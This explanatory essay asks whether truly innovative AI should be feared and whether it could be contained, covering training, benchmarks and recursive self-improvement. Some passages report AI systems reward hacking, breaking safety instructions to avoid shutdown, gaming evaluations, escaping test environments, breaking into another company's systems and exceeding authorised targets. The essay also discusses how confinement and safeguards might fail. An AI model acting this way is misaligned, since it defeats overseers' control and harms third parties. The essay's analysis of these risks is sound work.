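# Truly innovative artificial intelligence: whether to fear its arrival, and how it could be contained

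## The question and the background it needs

Truly innovative artificial intelligence is a system that can produce, judge and use ideas that appear neither in its training data nor in its makers' plans, and can do so in more than one field. Researchers disagree about how close any existing system comes. The prospect of such a system raises the questions of whether people should fear its arrival and whether they could keep it from acting on the world without permission.

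Whether to fear a truly innovative AI depends partly on whether it can be contained. Engineers make most machines safe by anticipating failures. The designer of a lift, for example, lists the ways it can fail and fits a brake or a sensor for each, so its safety depends on how complete the list is. If a system is designed to have ideas its makers did not have, their list will be incomplete, and safety will depend more on containment, which means external limits that keep a system's effects within a permitted set, whatever its goals are. Containment does not require anyone to predict what the system will do within those limits. A spectator cannot foresee the moves of a strong chess program, but knows that it will only output moves, because it controls nothing else. If equally firm limits were available for a general system, its originality would give much less cause for fear. Otherwise, any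 case for calm has to rest on the system's goals.

### How developers build language models and agents

Most of the present debate concerns language models, the networks at the core of today's chatbots and agents. Developers train them first to predict text and then by reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. A network consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives billions or trillions of examples. For text, it predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.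 Developers don't write rules of grammar or facts of chemistry into the network. It ends up containing whatever improved its predictions, which is one reason developers cannot simply look up what it will do.

A network that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, and its continuation of a question may not be an answer. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Sometimes the reward follows human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it can depend on an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code passes its tests. Such checks matter for originality because they reward any method that passes, including one that nobody has written down, whereas prediction pulls a model towards what people have already written. But a model can also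 get a high score by a method the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might pass a set of tests with code that recognises the tests and does nothing else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models. "Imitation of human text" therefore seems a poorer description of current systems than of those of a few years ago.

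Training produces a file of weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download, while others keep them private and sell access. Containing a model with private weights requires guarding the file as well as monitoring what the running system does.

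A chatbot and an agent can run on the same weights. With a chatbot, a person types a question, the model produces text, and nothing further happens unless the person acts on it. An agent is a model connected to tools, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Software around the model, called scaffolding, treats the model's output as an instruction (open this file, run this program, fetch this web page), carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next instruction. An agent repairing a faulty program may go round this loop hundreds of times as it reads the code, changes lines, runs the tests and reads the errors. The person reading a chatbot's output is a safeguard, though an unreliable one, that an agent lacks unless somebody builds in a replacement.

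One possible replacement for containment is alignment, the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what its makers and users intend. A perfectly aligned system would hardly need containing, but nobody can yet certify one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), established by the UN General Assembly in 2025, found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and pointed to laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Developers therefore also run systems in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside it. An escape is any effect beyond those permitted, even if the system never leaves the machine it runs on.

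A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best people in practically every field. A truly innovative AI need not be one. It could have new and useful ideas in chemistry and engineering and still negotiate worse than most adults.

### Early statements of the worry

The worry is as old as the electronic computer, and it began as a dispute about originality. In the nineteenth century Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". The mathematician Alan Turing discussed her remark in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk that BBC Radio broadcast on 15 May that year. He accepted that it described how people then used computers but denied that it limited how they could use them. He agreed that a machine does only what its orders make it do, but argued that the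 person who gives the orders need not know what will follow from them, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

If machines could think, Turing said in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, they might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He granted, for the sake of argument, that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said humanity would feel humbled even so. He did not examine whether turning off the power would work. He called the danger remote, though close enough to "give us anxiety". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk from about the same date for a BBC discussion programme, he said more bluntly that we should expect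 the machines to take control at some stage.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explicitly linked originality to control. He wrote that the public assumed nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and concluded that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. He rejected the premise, citing checkers programs that already adjusted their own strategy from records of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, these programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

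Wiener's second argument was that people may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, yet understand it too late. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no signals about their position, so the patient falls. On this view, an off switch is of little use unless someone knows in time that it should be pressed. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He therefore advised people to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. The checkers programs only partly support the argument, because they were original but could only move pieces on a board. The danger arises when a fast and surprising machine is connected to something that matters. Wiener's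 own example was a learning machine in charge of the nuclear button, trained on war games whose rules for victory left out national survival.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso depends on the machine's cooperation, which is itself in doubt. Good still supported the project, because he believed that human survival depended on building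 the machine early. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, but declined to guess what principles its successors would work on. Those successors would be a new kind of AI in the strict sense that they would be built on different principles from today's models, so evidence about today's models may not apply to them. Good also thought it more likely than not that the first machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

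Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was the first in this line of thought to ask at any length whether the machine could be kept locked up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he responded to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". If you were shut in your house with only a narrow data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he thought, you could surely come up with helpful advice, over some years of your own time, that would incidentally set you free.

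At the story's ratio of a million to one, a year inside the house lasts about 32 seconds outside, so the masters would have read perhaps a few pages before the prisoner's years were up. The prisoner would get very few exchanges but could think about each at great length, and would escape only if the masters acted on the advice. The story makes it plausible that a channel for useful answers is a weak point, but it falls well short of showing that every form of confinement must fail, and Vinge's word "intrinsically" is stronger than his argument supports. He also objected on economic grounds that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would make it clearly less able, and that competition would favour the developers who left them out. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

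The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a similar doubt in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), an article for Scientific American. He observed that nobody had yet invented a firewall that was secure against ordinary humans, let alone superintelligent machines. He preferred to work on the machine's purpose, as Wiener had suggested.

### Sales claims, alarm and measured capability

All of these arguments are about systems that did not exist at the time of writing, and people often dismiss them along with the advertising for systems that do exist. Discussions of AI hype mix three things that need not occur together. A sales claim is a statement about a product by someone who profits if others believe it. Alarm is a statement about what might go wrong, whether or not a careful argument supports it. Measured capability is what a system has done on a defined task, under conditions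 that others can check.

A false sales claim about a chatbot is evidence about that chatbot and its seller, but weak evidence about what another laboratory may build later, and weaker still if that is a new kind of AI. People are still tempted to infer future failure from past failure because the field has had several "AI winters", periods when promised capabilities failed to appear and funding dried up. In The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence*, two founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied that heavier-than-air flight also had a record of failure until it worked, and that a sceptic needs some reason why AI can never succeed.

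Alarm needs the same sorting. Russell called the Hollywood story, in which a machine spontaneously turns evil and sends out killer robots, "just silly". He worried instead about a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want, and the two Cambridge founders also expected indifference rather than hostility. Ridiculing the Hollywood story doesn't answer that concern. The categories also overlap, since a company that warns the public about the power of its own product is also advertising it.

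Measurement is the best of the three guides, but it is flawed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they leave out many of the complications of real work. Abilities are also uneven, so a system may excel at hard exam questions and fail at some basic tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation, so passing a safety test may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

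Conflicting claims should be settled by independent tests and primary records. A primary record is a document made close to the event, such as an incident report, a log or a published proof. A laboratory's figures about its own product are only claims until someone outside the laboratory has checked them. Its admission of a failure deserves somewhat more trust because the laboratory has less motive to invent one, though it may still leave things out.

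The Panel cites one measurement that shows both the use and the limits of this rule. Researchers found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, if leading systems can complete a day's programming now, they would be able to complete three to eight days' worth a year later. The trend is strong and does not depend on sellers' claims. But it covers only certain software tasks, and a task's length is weak evidence of whether its solution was new.

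In late 2026 agents work for hours on their own, and several laboratories have reported escapes from test environments. Some leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July, mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with growing capabilities. But it still lists reliability and complex multi-step projects among the weaknesses of current systems. No existing system is generally agreed to be a superintelligence.

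## What would make an AI truly innovative

Turing (1950) had answered Lovelace's objection, that a machine originates nothing, at greater length in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a year before the radio talks. He conceded that Lovelace had no evidence of originality in the machines she knew. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other machine that works in discrete steps. If any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so too. Being only a calculating machine therefore doesn't imply that a machine cannot originate anything, though the argument doesn't establish that any machine does.

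Turing then took up two variants of the objection. To the claim that a machine can never do anything "really new", he replied that nobody can be sure his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by his teachers. He thought it a better objection that a machine can never take us by surprise, but he answered that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had guessed in a hurry, for example by assuming that the voltage in two places ought to be the same. He thought his critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. His reply still holds, since developers can have a language model's weights without knowing what it will do.

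Surprise is too weak a test of originality, though, because it depends on the observer as much as on the machine. The voltages surprised Turing because he had been careless. Programmers are often surprised by their own bugs, and anyone can be surprised by a random number. A program can also be unpredictable without being inventive. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

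Another passage of the same paper comes closer to what people usually mean by originality. Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, in which an incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away unless the pile is large enough for it to keep growing. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them produces, on average, less than one idea in return. In a few minds, it produces a whole theory, including ideas several steps removed from the first. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that does the same. He admitted that the comparison was no argument, but it focuses attention on what a system does with an idea rather than on how onlookers feel about the result.

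### Three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and described three ways of doing so. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The second is to explore a space of ideas whose rules people already accept, as a poet does by writing a new limerick or a chemist does by finding another molecule of a known type. The third is to transform the space by changing one of its rules. Chemists thought of organic molecules as basically strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

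Boden conceded that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that the old rules excluded, so someone has to judge how fundamental the change is. People can take years to agree on that, which is a reason to be wary of claims of a "breakthrough" when a result is first announced.

Boden also distinguished two senses of "new". In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagined a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare said it first, but the idea is new to the girl, and she deserves credit for it. An idea is new to history only if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. Boden's example from computing was an AI program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s. The design won a patent, which requires that an invention not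 be obvious to a person skilled in the art.

A truly innovative AI must produce ideas that are new to it, so ideas from its training data do not count. We can check whether an idea is new to the girl by asking what she has read, but this is very hard to check for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. It is easier to establish that nobody has had the idea before, which would mean it cannot have been in the data. The definition does not require ideas to be new to history, but if a system only rediscovers ideas, it will be hard to prove that they did not come from its training data.

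Boden thought that combination was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer. A program can easily put any two stored ideas together, but discarding the dull combinations takes a vast knowledge of the world. Seeing why sleep resembles knitting, for example, requires knowing that people mend clothes and that rest mends a worried mind. She found the same gap between producing ideas and judging them in transformation. Evolutionary programs of the time could easily change their own rules and produce startling pictures, but in her examples a person picked the best picture in each generation. Language models have since acquired much of the background knowledge she described as missing. It is less clear whether they have acquired the judgement, which is why the definition requires a system to judge its ideas as well as produce them.

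### The Lovelace Test

Turing proposed that a machine counts as thinking if it can pass for a person in conversation. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that this test rewards trickery and that the programs' builders know they are only fooling people. Bringsjord also rejected mere surprise as a criterion. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), which discusses his proposal, says that surprising results "do not equate to creativity".

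The Lovelace Test, an alternative to the Turing Test, concerns the relation between a system, its output and its maker. A system passes if it produces some output, if it can do so again (which rules out a hardware fault), and if neither its maker nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

Whether a system passes the original Lovelace Test depends on what counts as its makers being able to explain its output. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reported the criticism that no system can ever pass, because anyone able to build the system could, with enough time, trace how the output arose. Learning systems would fail too, since the maker could work out what data led to the result. On a looser reading, the test is far too easy. Nobody can give a satisfying account of why a large network chose one word over another,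 even when the word is wrong, so a model would pass by inventing a court case or miscounting the letters in a word. Opacity depends on what makers understand, and an opaque system can be entirely unoriginal. An explainable result can also be original, as when a mathematician explains exactly how she arrived at a new proof.

Riedl's replacement test leaves out the system's maker. A human evaluator picks a type of artefact and a set of constraints, and the system has to satisfy them. His example was a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A second person vetoes constraints that an average human could not meet. The score is the number of constraints the system handles before it fails, averaged over evaluators. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass. Any current chatbot can write that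 story in seconds. The test is a sensible measure of flexible competence, but passing it is little evidence of originality because it requires only what an unskilled amateur can do.

### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers who know a test's task in advance can get a high score by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. The score then reflects how much they supplied. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores well if it masters tasks that differ a lot from anything it has met, with little prior knowledge and little practice. To make comparison with people fair, he wants tasks that presuppose only what humans seem to be born with, such as an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue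 goals, and a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, is the third generation of a benchmark series that applies this idea. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The scoring, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out, counts actions and compares them with a human baseline:

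$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the system needs 100, the system scores 1% rather than 10% because the ratio is squared. Squaring penalizes systems that try everything until something works. A system that beats the human baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but the total stays between 0% and 100%. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score, so it measures how much experience a system needs, regardless of how much computation it uses.

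When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The same article shows how a high score can depend on human preparation. With software that people had crafted for one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game, but it scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. By September, OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

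The two set-ups differ in the harness, the scaffolding that feeds the model the game and manages its memory. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and compress long histories instead of losing them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also notes that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

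Which figure measures the model's ability to learn? OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It was puzzled that Sol did so badly at simple games when, by its account, the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and it attributed much of the trouble to lost reasoning. Chollet's response, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, was that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, while general settings open to every customer are fair as long as the tester reports them. That seems right, since a person who forgot her train of thought after every move would also play badly, and we would not blame her intelligence. ARC Prize still believes that a future system with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and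 62.7% is the number for comparing models. For containment the higher number matters more, because people deploy a model with its scaffolding, and the limits have to hold against the two together.

Astra, run in the adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its methods are perhaps more revealing. It invented a shorthand for the state of each game and for its plans. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote its own tools for a maze game with guards and patrols, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. On a small scale, it was producing ideas about an unfamiliar world, testing them and using them.

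One reason not to conclude too much from these scores is that the models may have trained on similar puzzles. Anthropic already knew the format when it built Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model improved far less on Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, and it did worse than its predecessor where one game combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with such training but doesn't prove it. The same suspicion applies to any later model, including Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also criticizes Chollet's general approach on the grounds that a benchmark built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class.

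The deeper limitation is that people designed the games and can solve all of them, so whatever a system discovers there is new only to the system. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it lists "open-ended innovation" among the things its next benchmarks might try to evaluate. Chollet's deliberate choice of a human yardstick also limits how well the test can detect innovation. He observes that human minds are specialised and can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions. A system could be highly original in solving such puzzles, and a test made of puzzles that people find easy would not detect it.

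### Training on the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test much closer to historical discovery. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it artificial general intelligence.

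The cut-off date solves the problem of the unread girl, because we know the theory was not in anything the system has read. General relativity is also a very clear case of transformation, because Einstein gave up the fixed space and time in which physicists had placed gravity. And the system could check its ideas against the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades and Newton's theory did not explain.

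Running the test properly would be difficult. A single modern footnote in a scanned old book could reveal the answer. The experimenters know the answer and might unintentionally steer the system towards it, through their choice of books or by asking about falling lifts. If the system proposed a thousand theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have supplied the judgement. The written record before 1911 is also far smaller than the data today's models learn from, so the system might fail only because it had too little to read.

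Even a clear failure on Hassabis's test would show little about how dangerous a system is, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Boden recalls that Seymour Papert, one of the founders of AI research, used to warn against "the superhuman human fallacy", the claim that AI has failed because it can't match the greatest human minds. A system could have many new and consequential ideas without coming close to Einstein. Passing the test would be strong evidence of originality in physics, but the definition requires originality in more than one field.

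### Hard cases

The most famous original move by a machine is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind later said that the network AlphaGo had learned from human games put the chance of a person playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo's search favoured the move anyway, and AlphaGo won. The program produced a new idea, judged it and used it, so it falls short of the definition only because it could only play Go. In Boden's terms this was exploration, because the rules of the game did not change. AlphaGo would score low on Chollet's measure, because it had practised on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Efficient learning may be a good sign of intelligence, but a program can produce new ideas without it if the developer can pay for enough practice.

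Mathematics offers a cleaner test than Go, because a problem that nobody has solved has no published answer to remember. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, has a FrontierMath set of 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On the fixed budget, Astra solved two of them, or about 3%. That rate is low, though solving two such problems would be a good year's work for a mathematician. Solutions have to be checked in case they were already published in an old journal and overlooked, but a fixed list and a fixed budget prevent a developer from reporting only the successes.

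OpenAI's own announcement is much larger and harder to assess. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (TNW, October 2026) reports that the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and by 7 October other mathematicians had had only one day to read them. A Lean check settles whether a proof establishes the formal statement, which makes such proofs an attractive output for a confined system. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, that nobody had proved it before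 and that it is worth knowing. Even if most of the results hold up, we can't calculate the model's success rate without knowing how many attempts it made.

In biology, the dispute is about credit. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, September 2026). *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) then reported a complaint from a group in Copenhagen, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the decisive idea came from the group, Claude did not originate it, even if the idea was absent from the training data. "Helped discover" fits either account. Any claim of this sort ought to come with a dated log of what the scientists told the model and what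 it replied, which would settle most of the question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not recall the answers from training. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering. The original authors rejected both results, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers harshly. Still, these agents carried out the research but did not convince specialists with their results.

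The stronger cases come from fields where results can be checked automatically. Go has a winner and Lean accepts or rejects a proof, so a system can generate many candidates and test each one without a human judge. The evidence of originality is much weaker where only an expert can judge what matters. I expect the gap to narrow, but the evidence so far suggests that AI systems meet the definition only in part, and mostly where success is easy to recognise.

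### Innovation in means and in ends

A truly innovative system need not be a new kind of AI. If a descendant of today's language models, trained by the same methods of prediction and reward, began to settle open questions in chemistry, law and engineering, it would be innovative without working on a new principle. Much of what researchers have learned about present models would still apply to it. Conversely, a machine built on an entirely new principle might only read handwriting using less electricity, and produce no new ideas. So even if originality is rare in today's models, it does not follow that innovative AI requires a new principle.

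It also matters whether a system innovates in means, by finding a route to its goal that nobody had listed, or in ends, by adopting a goal that nobody gave it. None of the tests above measures innovation in ends. ARC Prize includes "goal-setting" among the abilities that its games require, but uses the term to mean working out which final state the designer counts as a win. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly points out that Chollet's definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals.

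An AI system with no purposes of its own can still push against the limits its makers set, in pursuit of the goal they gave it. Training by reward encourages this. Turing noticed that when a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information the teacher can convey. A reward for passing a test therefore specifies almost nothing about how to pass it, which makes reward hacking possible.

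After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of this tendency, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. These are the developer's own figures from a single test, and another test might rank the two models differently. Sol did not need a new goal to behave this way, because it was trying other routes to its assigned task after the permitted ones did not work.

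To get past a safeguard that blocks only the routes on a list, a system needs original ideas in just one field, computer security. Those ideas can be checked automatically, because an attempt to break in either works or fails.

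## When a new kind of AI could arrive

Forecasts of when a truly innovative AI will arrive depend on what forecasters think today's systems still lack, and researchers disagree about that. Some think the systems lack nothing essential, and that present methods will get there at a rising pace as developers hand more of AI research to AI. Others think the field needs a different principle, in which case the date depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet. Sceptics think the goal is decades away, or too vague to forecast. Only people who think a new principle is necessary have to expect a truly innovative AI to be a new kind of AI.

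### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's argument that machines would design ever better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion, needs a further premise about how hard each improvement is to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. Steady percentage growth is not enough for an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% also grows exponentially without making anyone extremely rich, as a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, points out.

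People call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean very different things by it. Two researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a note on the confusion (METR, 2026). Some writers count any feedback from a model to its successors, and by that definition the process began years ago. Others use the term only if the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or if the process runs without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it for AI that fully builds its own successor, which the company says has not happened yet.

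Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same chips, a more capable model adds to the research effort, and research effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three:

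$$\text{loop strength} = \varepsilon_{\text{research}\to\text{algorithms}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}\to\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{algorithms}\to\text{capability}}$$

The acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1.

Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the link from research to algorithms at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. This figure already allows for good ideas getting harder to find. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, the link from capability back to research has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more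 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and his co-authors think even 9% is too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. On these figures its strength is a little over one half. Suppose it is exactly one half and stays there. An improvement then leads to half as much further improvement, which leads to a quarter as much, and the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Progress would settle at about twice the pace it would have had without the loop, and stay there as long as people kept adding researchers and chips. At a strength of 0.9 the multiple would be ten, and at 1 there would be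 no finite limit. A loop with a strength below 1 is like Turing's "subcritical" pile, with research results in place of neutrons. So a large speed-up doesn't imply a runaway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model with a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics.

The strength may also fall as the parts of the process that AI cannot speed up take a larger share of the time. If writing code takes half the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole project goes only twice as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, reports that the company already waits longer for people to review code as Claude produces more of it. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including data and the chips needed to run experiments.

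#### What is happening inside Anthropic

Anthropic has released more figures about the loop than most developers have. In September 2026 it reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work Claude leads. In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached a threshold it had set for itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

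Anthropic then let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November METR published a rather different picture. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the multiple is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid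 slowdown calls, research group says*.

This is the best outside evidence about the loop, but it has serious gaps. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions by saying that the details would give competitors a road map. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much, and he notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

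By the arithmetic above, a loop of strength one half would produce a doubling, so a doubling doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. METR's result is a reason to take the loop seriously as a cause, but it doesn't settle whether the pace will level off or keep rising. Informal staff polls suggest a larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a gain of nearly twelvefold over the 16 points they considered would have reached the threshold. But the internal model is further up the index than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points, and METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Still, staff had reported half as much a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, so the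 average gain per point may hide a recent rise.

#### Whether the loop is close to the threshold

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. Public benchmarks imply that GPT-5.6 Sol can succeed at that rate on tasks about four hours long, which is 16 times longer. Naam also notes that although Claude leads much of the work in Anthropic's chart, the chart contains no research tasks that AI completed autonomously.

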